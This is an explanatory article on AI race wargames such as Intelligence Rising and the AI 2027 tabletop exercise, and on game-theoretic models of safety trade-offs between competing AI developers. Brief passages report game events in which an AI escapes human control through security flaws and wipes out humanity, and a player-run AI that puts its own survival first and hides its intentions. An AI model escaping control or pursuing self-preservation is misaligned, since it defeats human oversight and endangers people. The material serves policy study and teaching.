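# How scenario games model AI development races between labs and states, and what they leave out

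## What is an AI race game, and what is it for?

An AI race game is an exercise in which people, or occasionally computer programs, play actors competing to develop advanced AI. The usual actors are the US and Chinese governments and the companies that build the most capable systems. Researchers, think tanks and governments run these games to explore how the competition might unfold and to give people practice at decisions they may face. The method descends from military wargaming. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed the best documented example, Intelligence Rising. A session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to the game's project page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

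TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), by the journalist Billy Perrigo, describes a session in Paris with twelve players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Both sides wanted to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any task better, faster and cheaper than a person. About an hour in, when the year in the game was 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator, who runs the game and describes its world, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories. With human-level systems within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. When the game reached 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. The model improved itself,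 escaped human control through security flaws it had discovered, and wiped out humanity with new nanotechnology.

The players chose the export ban, the neglect of safety and the deployment, but the facilitator and the rules determined that a ban makes an invasion more likely and that an unsafe model can kill everyone. TIME notes that the rules reflect their designers' view that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Anyone who wants to learn from such a game has to distinguish the players' choices from the consequences set by the facilitator and the rules.

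A few terms come up often. The American ban targeted China's *compute*, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI models. A *frontier lab* is a company developing the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why theft and cybersecurity matter so much in these games. Developers train a model on data instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so it may end up pursuing goals they did not intend. This is called *misaligned AI*, and it ended the game in Paris.

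### Scenarios, exercises, wargames and models

People often use "scenario", "exercise", "wargame" and "model" as if they were interchangeable. The main difference lies in who makes the choices.

In a written scenario, the author makes all the decisions, so even when the scenario is detailed and well argued, its actors never surprise the author. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a well-known scenario of an AI race. Strategists have written scenarios since at least the 1960s, when Herman Kahn pioneered the technique at RAND. The oil company Shell made it popular in business by using it to get through the 1973 oil crisis. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a chapter first published in 2019 by Shahar Avin, who later helped to create Intelligence Rising, surveys ways of thinking about AI's future. Avin argues that predictions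 by single experts fare poorly because each expert sees part of the picture and misses how the parts feed back on one another.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play, usually a few hours long, in which players decide what their characters do as events unfold. An author may write the opening, but the ending is not scripted. A written scenario can easily serve as the opening. For example, Contrary Research runs a game for five teams that takes its starting world from *AI 2027* and lets the teams depart from it.

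A full-scale wargame works on the same principle but needs far more time and staff. It runs for several days, sometimes more than a week, and takes months or even more than a year to plan. It needs note-takers, several facilitators and often a "white cell", a group whose only job is to decide what players' actions achieve. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that this format can represent complicated interactions in much finer detail. They class Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise. They put the decision game at the small end of the scale. Its players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually have no effect on what happens next. Soldiers often use "exercise" to mean something else, and wargamers at IDA, a US defence research institute, do not normally count a command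 post exercise with real equipment and ships as wargaming.

A formal model has no human players. A theorist specifies the actors, their options and their goals, then derives their behaviour mathematically. Anyone can check the derivation, or change one number and see how the result changes, which no tabletop exercise allows. But the theorist has to fix the list of options in advance. In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, Parson (1996) warned that a model-builder can impose a narrow definition of a problem by default, without examining it. He was writing about climate models, which included other countries' strategies only as an assumption, such as every nation cutting emissions by 20 percent. Game-theoretic models of an AI race improve on this because each actor responds to the others, but the actors can only choose moves that the theorist included.

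### When role-play suits a question

Parson wanted games to fill that gap, and set out when they are worth the effort. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) take three conditions from Parson's work: the important outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents, the choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. They add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that people expect large changes and that the decision makers are in conflict.

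Competition over AI, like climate policy, meets the condition about interacting decisions. Parson points out that nobody can assess an American carbon tax without asking how the oil exporters in OPEC would respond. The effect of an export ban on chips likewise depends on how China responds. But Parson adds that when the other actors are numerous and deal with one another through markets, an analyst can project their reactions without guessing at their strategies. Role-play therefore suits a contest between two states and a handful of frontier labs much better than it suits the spread of AI through millions of ordinary businesses, where an economist's model would probably work better.

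The choices are also poorly known. In the early games of Avin and colleagues, players could attempt anything. They taxed technology companies or broke them up, lured away each other's researchers, spied, bargained over data and funding, and interfered with the supply of AI hardware. There was no agreed list of moves to build a model from.

A White House planning process illustrates how many organisations can be involved. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that it began in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce met in the Situation Room with the government's science and intelligence offices. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other. The details remain classified. Parson might have had doubts about the setting, having judged these methods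 unsuitable where a political body needs direct advice, because players are more willing to suggest half-formed ideas when the exercise is somewhat removed from their real decisions.

The United States and China clearly meet Armstrong's requirement of conflict. His requirement that large changes be expected is more open to dispute. If AI advanced slowly, a forecaster could extrapolate from past cases and a game would add little. Avin and colleagues admit that their game assumes fast progress. They chose this assumption partly because role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, partly for drama, and partly because decision makers would need the most preparation if change came quickly. They tell players about this bias in every debrief.

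### What happens in a session

Players take the parts of particular people. The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising had eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each player pursues the character's goals within real-world constraints, but without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, the designers wanted about one action in ten to be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening in reality.

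Each turn represents two years of game time in the standard format that CSER describes, so a session of five to seven turns covers ten to fourteen years. In each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to actions, some public and some secret, without knowing what the others have decided. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions together and describes the new state of the world, and the next turn starts from there. Play typically continues until someone builds *radically transformative AI* (RTAI), the game's term for AI that changes most of life and society in a practically irreversible way, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the debrief, the facilitator reveals whatever was secret, and players can object to how the game resolved their actions.

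Deciding what an action achieves is called adjudication, and there are three basic ways to do it.

- **Judgement.** The facilitator decides, drawing on a personal picture of how the world works. This copes with any action a player can invent, but a different facilitator might decide otherwise. Matrix games discipline the judgement by making players argue for their actions. At the Schar Strategic Gaming Project, players justify what they do by its credibility and their resources.
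- **Fixed rule.** The outcome follows from conditions that the designers wrote down in advance. A technology tree, for example, is a chart that stops a team from researching a technology before it has the earlier ones. Rules treat every group alike, but they cover only what the designers foresaw.
- **Dice.** Somebody sets the odds and chance does the rest. In the 2020 game a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it had assigned to a research project. Dice stop players from treating an uncertain result as a sure thing, although the odds themselves are still a designer's or facilitator's opinion.

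Real games mix these methods. Intelligence Rising has used a technology tree and dice for research, and a facilitator's judgement for much of the politics. Some recent games use a language model to adjudicate. The Contrary Research game, for example, has no dice. An AI game master processes every team's moves at once and narrates the result. This is still adjudication by judgement, but it relies on assumptions the model absorbed in training instead of a facilitator's experience.

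These games relied on judgement at first and gradually added more rules. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a three-person AI role-play with Avin, who worked at Cambridge. In CSER's words, it "did not end well". Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the free-form version in more than 30 events of 3 to 70 participants. A five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first structured version, with set teams and a technology tree, which made sessions more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator. An online version followed in 2020, and in 2022 a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over development. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. By then the White House had run its own exercises,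 and RAND and the AI Futures Project have also built games about advanced AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes software that can take roles and assess outcomes in open-ended wargames.

### Research and teaching

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguished four purposes of policy games in a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. Analysts use *system exploration* games to learn how experts think a problem works. They might have chip engineers and diplomats play through an export ban to see where the players understand it differently. In *alternative conditions* games, analysts vary the circumstances and compare what players decide, perhaps with one developer six months ahead in some sessions and two years ahead in others. *Innovation* games are for finding options that break with the status quo.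 *Evaluation* games are for judging players' actions against a standard, such as whether a team noticed the theft of its model weights in time to respond.

All four depend on collecting data. The comparison of conditions is especially demanding, because it needs repeated sessions that differ in one respect and match in the others. Parson thought complex games unsuitable for most experiments for this very reason, according to a 2007 blog post about Parson's work, *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?*

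The product of a teaching game is instead what its players learn. It can succeed even if nobody records the results, and its designers already know the lesson. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. One of its stated aims is to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students. Gruetzemacher, who facilitated the Paris session, told TIME that players should leave with a "visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That is a legitimate aim for a lesson, but it makes a catastrophe in the game weak evidence about how a real race would end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the game is still useful for exploring plausible futures because players can attempt almost anything. The argument is more convincing for what players do to one another than for how the game's world responds. It also fits the Hoover Institution's more modest view that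 wargames in general do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show why and how an outcome came about.

In an essay on games in military education, Bartels recommends role-play for experienced students from different specialties, who can learn a great deal from one another. She also warns that players may learn wrong lessons that the play strongly reinforces, so instructors generally need to correct them afterwards. Parson goes further and doubts whether games can teach decision makers the essentials of a complex problem at all. A designer who tries must assume that the game has captured something true, important and lasting, and that nothing the players understand better will outweigh it in practice. A former official who played in Paris may well have known more than the designers about how Beijing would respond to an export ban. Parson proposes letting participants challenge the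 design as equals and test the game's lessons against their own experience in a critical debrief. The blog post is more hopeful, suggesting that a game might be worth running just to make a decision maker attend to a neglected threat, provided that its designers have judged the threat correctly.

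## How do the rules turn the rivalry into a game?

Each rule of Intelligence Rising reflects an assumption about what drives competition over AI. When the designers give a government two actions per turn, they assume that political attention is scarce. When they make a safe outcome depend on a dice roll, they assume that nobody can be certain an advanced system is safe. The rules below come mainly from the online version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left its core largely unchanged over the 43 games they report. Several numbers come from *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated slide deck that introduces players to the game.

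### Teams, turns and actions

Four teams play: the US government, the Chinese government and one large technology company from each country, such as Alphabet or Microsoft for the US and Tencent or Baidu for China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players may now run OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a larger group can add another company. The states compete with each other, as do the companies, and each company's government can fund it, regulate it or try to take it over. Avin and colleagues wanted to see how the relationship between governments and companies would change as AI made the companies richer, and how far states would pay for the harm that their national champions did.

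All the teams commit to their moves at once, so each has to guess what the others will do, as a real government does when it plans export controls without knowing what its rival is about to build. If they took turns, the last team could respond to what it saw. Teams can ask one another about their plans during negotiations, but nobody has to answer truthfully. A wrong guess is more serious because each turn covers two years, so a government that ignores a problem for one turn loses half a presidential term.

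A team gets two policy actions per turn, and players can propose anything they like. The designers describe the limit as an "attention economy". A US team that spends one action on a crisis over Taiwan and the other on the coming election has no action left for AI regulation that turn, even if its players are worried about AI. According to the slides, at least one of the two actions must be public.

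### Research along a technology tree

Research does not use up policy actions. Instead, every turn, each team assigns all of its AI "talent", a single number that combines researchers, data and compute. Players argued so much over compute that the designers eventually built a separate mechanism for it, at a participant's request.

A team can put talent into basic research, which opens up new technologies, or into development, which turns known technologies into products and capabilities. In the slides' example from the first level of the tree, a research paper on a general language model earns a team one point of talent, a product that continues a user's text earns a point of budget, and an automated propaganda capability earns a point of soft power. The team can then spend budget to hire more talent, which helps it research the next technology, so early success makes later success more likely.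 In 2019 the designers had in mind the AI lab DeepMind, where a concentration of strong researchers attracted more. They now see compute as the main thing that keeps leaders ahead.

The online version has a simple tree with two lanes. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, and basic research at the fourth leads to two possible kinds of RTAI. The first is AGI, which the game defines as a system that acts as an agent with its own goals. The second is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler in which many specialised services together provide what a single general agent would.

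The technology tree also includes safety technologies, which require the same talent as everything else on it. This is how the game represents the trade-off between speed and safety, since researchers who are making a system safer can't also be making it more capable.

No team fully controls the pace. The facilitator can announce that someone outside the game has made a discovery, and startups sometimes appear as shocks, so a company that holds back a breakthrough may gain nothing by waiting. The designers also set AI progress to be faster than their own median estimates, partly because the world's politics are still familiar enough for people to play if RTAI arrives within a few turns.

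### Power and secrecy

Each team has a budget and separate scores for hard, soft and cyber power. Hard power is military force. Soft power is persuasion, such as shaping public opinion, attracting talent or getting a law passed. Teams use cyber power to hack others and defend themselves. They can spend their budget to build up any of the three kinds of power.

Companies have these scores too, so a company can resist its own government. When a US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may ask for an internal stability check, which represents opposition in Congress. The company may also get to defend itself with soft power, which represents a court challenge. The facilitators treat nationalisation in China as far easier, and this assumption matters a great deal once governments step in.

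Teams can keep their policy actions and research allocations secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. This secrecy gives teams most of their reason to spy, since a company can sign a treaty against dangerous research and continue that research in private. Teams usually use cyber power to discover hidden research and steal the results. Companies and states can pool their cyber power for defence, but the outcome of an attack still depends on a dice roll, so even a well-defended lab may have its work stolen.

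### Side effects, elections and broken promises

New AI products create "concerns", predefined problems that players can take actions to reduce. The designers deliberately built a cycle in which companies race ahead and governments must deal with the consequences, unless they regulate early or invest in foresight. An economist would call these concerns externalities, because the company collects the budget point for its product while another player spends an action to reduce the harm.

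The teams share a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when concerns go unaddressed or when hostile acts occur between the United States and China. It replaced the 2020 version's "world chaos" score, which also covered the risk that hype about AI would distract states from inequality or climate change. Every team can gain from actions that reduce stability, and no team has a special duty to restore it.

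The US team faces an election every two turns. A dice roll decides it, but the facilitator takes account of the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. A new president may drop the previous one's agreements, so other teams have reason to doubt any American promise meant to last more than four years. The Chinese team has no election roll. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be among the biggest variables in the game.

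Parties can also break their own agreements. In an optional defection check, the facilitator secretly asks each party to a treaty whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put real effort into verification when they made the deal. The rule is modeled on arms control, where states put time and political capital into an inspection system long before anyone knows whether it was necessary.

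### Winning, losing and the last roll

The slides give a team two ways to win. It can safely develop AGI or CAIS, or it can lead the next-highest team by three points in one of its powers or in budget, and keep that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops a transformative system with insufficient safety measures.

A three-point lead represents a decisive advantage. Because only the gap counts, weakening a rival works as well as growing stronger. If China has 6 points of cyber power and the next team has 4, one more point gives China the three-point lead, and the other teams have one turn to catch up or attack before it wins. They can't tell whether a team is building up to defend itself or to win, which is often true in real arms races too.

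The slides list no victory that all four teams can share. A team that cooperates can avoid the collective loss, but the scoring gives it no other reward, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the game is implicitly zero-sum. If players want a good outcome for the whole world, that goal has to come from their own values or from the characters they play.

The safety check comes when a team deploys RTAI. The facilitator almost always offers the team a chance to delay first. If it goes ahead, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe. The team usually has to roll even if all parties have kept an agreement to wait until they could verify safety with very high confidence, because the designers treat making RTAI safe and getting states to cooperate as separate problems. When several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system spoils the ending for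 all of them. Facilitators varied in how they worked out how safe a system was, so the same research might have given a team better odds in one session than in another.

### An invented turn, with numbers

The following example turn takes one rule from the slides, that a six-sided die succeeds on a 5 or a 6 (a one-in-three chance). The number of dice, the thresholds and the odds of safety are invented.

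A lab is one breakthrough away from RTAI and has six research dice. It can put all six on the breakthrough, or move two to a safety project. A project succeeds if at least one of its dice succeeds. A rival government secretly tries to steal the result with three dice of cyber power. The theft needs one success, or two if the lab has spent a policy action on security. A successful theft gives the government the system but not the lab's safety work. Anyone who has the system deploys it immediately. The system is safe half the time, or five times in six if its owner has completed the safety project.

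The chance of at least one success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 91 percent for six dice, 80 percent for four and 56 percent for two. Moving two of six dice to safety lowers the lab's chance at the breakthrough by 11 percentage points and gives it a 56 percent chance of completing the safety work. Using an action on security cuts the thief's chance from 70 percent to 26 percent. The results below come from multiplying these probabilities and rounding.

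| The lab's plan | The lab succeeds and every deployed system is safe | Someone deploys an unsafe system | No breakthrough this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dice on capability, no security | 30% | 62% | 9% |
| Six dice on capability, with security | 40% | 52% | 9% |
| Four on capability, two on safety, with security | 48% | 32% | 20% |

Under these rules, even a completely selfish lab should invest in safety and publish its safety work. If that work also makes the thief's copy safer, the lab's own chance of a good result rises from 48 to 51 percent, because an unsafe system in the thief's hands would ruin the lab too.

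A designer can reverse this conclusion by changing a single threshold, though, without making the technology more dangerous or the players more reckless. If the breakthrough needs two successes instead of one and nothing else changes, six dice succeed 65 percent of the time and four dice only 41 percent. With security in place, the lab gets its good result 28 percent of the time if it puts everything into capability, and 24 percent if it splits its dice. A selfish lab that thinks only about this turn should now skip safety, although doing so raises the chance of an unsafe deployment from 16 to 37 percent.

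The rivalry matters here because a rival can finish before the lab gets another try. If the lab could replay this harder turn until it got its breakthrough, splitting the dice would end well 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the all-out sprint. The sprint is better only for a lab that expects somebody else to finish first.

A rival that uses one secret action to steal from an unprotected lab with all six dice on the easier breakthrough has a 64 percent chance of holding RTAI without any research of its own. To add security, the lab must use an action that it could have used for recruiting, and that action looks wasted if nobody attacks.

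### Later versions of Intelligence Rising

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research into governing frontier AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis, so in all 43 games they report, companies had a ready-made chart of technologies to pursue, while governments had to invent their own policies. Players on government teams often struggled to come up with effective regulation, and some of that difficulty may come from the game's design.

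The designers have returned to cards and dice around a table. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people who play online tend to lose interest or start answering email. A full game takes four to five hours and a short version about three, and attempts to shorten it further have failed. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, has also moved on to other subjects. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a session in which the charity, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency would present *Science 2030*, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science.

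### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project has built a game that has far fewer written rules and moves much faster. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy, and research is speeding up on both sides.

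Intelligence Rising players have to build up to a moment like this over several turns. The AI Futures Project skips the build-up because it considers April 2027 the last point in its scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before a company automates research engineering, and it doubts that any company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that point it expects governments to consider extreme moves, which the exercise is designed to explore. So play begins with the weights already stolen, whereas an Intelligence Rising team has to roll dice to attempt the theft.

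Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part in a session with about a dozen players, describes half-hour rounds that each covered a few months. Other players took the roles of the US President and a chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, where progress comes mainly from AI that helps build better AI. A four-hour session fits at most eight of these rounds, which even at three months each would cover only two years, the length of one turn in Intelligence Rising. In that time a government can't train a generation of researchers or build a chip factory, so players have to work with what their side has at the start.

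The most original part of the design is that somebody plays the AI. Adler took this role and began by rolling dice to set the AI's values. The organisers use dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones may or may not share human values. Adler rolled badly and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

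In Intelligence Rising, misalignment is only a check at the end. In the game Steven Adler played, a person acts on the AI's goals for the whole session and can make deals or hide intentions like any other player. This gives the humans a chance to notice something wrong and respond, but it also limits how clever the AI can be. Adler points out that a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would presumably have had better plans than his.

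*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028. By then, the leading American company has an AI that can do a remote employee's job, codes as well as the company's top engineers, and matches human experts on a growing list of other tasks. Each turn covers one to three months. The roles are the US government, China, the leading company's management, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, settles contested actions, and rolls dice when the result is truly uncertain. Because the company's management and safety team are separate roles, they can argue in front of everyone, whereas players in Intelligence Rising have that argument within a single team when they divide up their talent.

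The AI 2027 team also wants an online version that could reach millions of people. Language models would play the other characters, so nobody would have to facilitate. One reader who replied to the team's advertisement for a developer, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, wanted to help but had found "precious little mechanical information" about the exercise. Other groups have had to learn it by playing. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged to understand its mechanics, then wrote a new scenario about farming. *AGI animals wargame* describes the resulting game, which 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. The AI race took up so much of the play that the organisers would require more actions to be about animals next time. Intelligence Rising similarly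 makes sure research gets attention by requiring every team to allocate its talent each turn.

### How RAND's exercises differ

The policy research institute RAND runs shorter exercises in which the players all advise the same government. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios over about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of 13 or 14 players per run. By 2026, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reported on its page that it had run hundreds of simulations. Most of the scenarios do not require a race. In *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, 119 participants responded to a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

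Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, participants learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support and claims to have crossed the threshold to AGI. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and participants recommend a response to the President.

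Nobody plays China or the company, so neither can surprise the participants by reacting to their recommendations. But every group faces the same two situations, which makes their reasoning much easier to compare than in Intelligence Rising, where two groups may be in completely different worlds by the third turn.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise | Two Moonshots, as Predd and colleagues describe it |
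|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | US and Chinese governments and at least two companies | US government, China, a leading AI company, the public and the AIs, among others | Advisers to the US President; China and the company appear only in the briefing |
| **Clock** | Two years per turn; usually 10 to 14 years in all | A few months per half-hour turn | Two turns; China aims for AGI within 12 months |
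| **How progress is set** | Teams allocate talent along a technology tree and roll dice; the facilitator can add outside discoveries | The pace comes from the *AI 2027* scenario | The scenario's authors fix it in advance |
| **How safety is decided** | Teams research safety technologies, then face a safety check when they deploy RTAI | Dice set the AI's values, and a player acts on them | Participants weigh safety risks against the risk of falling behind China |
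| **Who adjudicates** | The facilitator, with fixed rules and dice | The facilitator, with dice for uncertain outcomes | The script supplies the second turn; the facilitator leads the discussion |

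## What do mathematical models say about safety in a race?

Theorists use formal models to work out how much safety rivals will give up for speed, usually assuming that each rival does whatever best serves its own goals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model that later authors keep returning to, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

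Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

The model also has a parameter for how much a team minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity*, *e*. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, so the team doesn't care who succeeds when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

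### Why a leader cuts corners

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *D* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − *D* to the laggard, because that is the chance its own AI works. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the laggard does better by overtaking when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

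With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The laggard could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, there is a 40 percent chance that the leader succeeds, which is worth 0.5 to the laggard. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to overtake. At enmity 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

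The more capable team wins in both cases, as it would have without a race, but the threat of being overtaken results in a 60 percent chance of disaster in the first case and 80 percent in the second. The lead is measured on the same scale as safety, so a rival could close a lead of 0.2 by giving up 0.2 of safety. Converting the lead into months would require a further assumption about how much time precautions take.

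### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. They solve the model for *n* teams under three assumptions about what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to 1. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses *D*/*e* as before, where *D* is now its lead over the second-best team.

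The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas produce when *µ* = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. When all capabilities are known, this is because the average gap between the best two teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so the leader has less room for precautions when there are more teams. As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At *µ* = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly,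 from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Risk is lowest throughout when teams know nobody's strength, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues present as their surprising result. It is less clear whether teams that already know their own strength should learn their rivals', though in the table doing so lowers risk at enmity 0.5. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study this question with a related model of states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). A state that learns its rivals' strength may cut its precautions sharply to win if the race is close, but feel less pressure to do so if the states are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information, with some exceptions. The 2013 model therefore doesn't support a general warning against openness between rivals.

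### When carelessness spreads

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gains nothing from finishing early except beating the other teams. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also rewards speed itself, and concludes that cutting corners is sometimes best for all the developers.

In the model, a population of virtual developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work *v* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

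If the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, the smaller earnings can be ignored. With *v* = 1.5 and the prize counted as 1 per unit of time for a developer working at normal speed, two safe developers get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers get 0.75 each if they avoid a setback, or 0.75(1 − *p*) on average. Safety is better for both when *p* is above 33 percent.

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5(1 − *p*), and leaves the safe developer with nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, its payoffs against the two add up to 2.25(1 − *p*) for being unsafe and 0.5 for being safe, so being unsafe is better until *p* reaches 78 percent. In general, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*).

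Between 33 and 78 percent, all developers would do better if everyone were safe, but carelessness spreads anyway, so Han and colleagues want regulation in this range. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33 percent, a safety rule would make developers worse off because they would lose more from reaching the prize later than they would gain from avoiding setbacks. The range that needs regulation grows with more than two teams, since one careless team is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

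Safety also depends on how far away the prize is. If it is very distant, what developers earn in each round outweighs it, and safe behaviour becomes dominant. Han and colleagues find that developers can then be too cautious, in which case encouraging risk would raise welfare.

Welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers, so harm to the public doesn't count. In the basic version, a setback doesn't hurt the other racer either. Han and colleagues report that sharing the damage among the racers leaves the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but this version also excludes harm to anyone outside the race. Their case against regulating low-risk races applies much better to a failed product launch than to the disaster that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. People may also respond to risk less predictably than the virtual developers do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development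 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the preregistered comparison between risk levels did not come out as predicted.

### When better safety technology fails to help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how making a technology safer can make a race to deploy it more dangerous.

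In one model, two states compete for a decisive advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. This gives both states a reason to wait that no team in the 2013 model has.

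The preliminary draft includes a worked example in which enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. The important quantity is the chance that deploying the most powerful version ends in disaster.

- If it is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy their most powerful version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can afford to wait, and neither state deploys its most powerful version unless they draw level.
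- Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use the weaker, safer version.

Suppose engineers reduce the danger of the powerful version from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent. Each deployment is safer, but the states stop holding back, so the overall chance of disaster rises. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the states are already using the most powerful version, any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. States that are more hostile to each other reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to reduce risk directly between bitter rivals.

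These figures describe the best case, because Stafford and colleagues report the least risky pattern of behaviour whenever several are stable. A modest safety improvement does harm if it arrives while the states are still holding back, but a large enough one avoids that harm, so the figures don't show that safety research is a bad idea.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In the 2013 model, a smaller known lead always means less safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the risk falls as the laggard catches up if the two competitors are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable but still behind. Such a laggard gambles on a technology it doesn't understand, because that is its only chance of winning. In the 2013 model, the laggard never gambles, because the leader knows exactly how much safety to give up to deter it.

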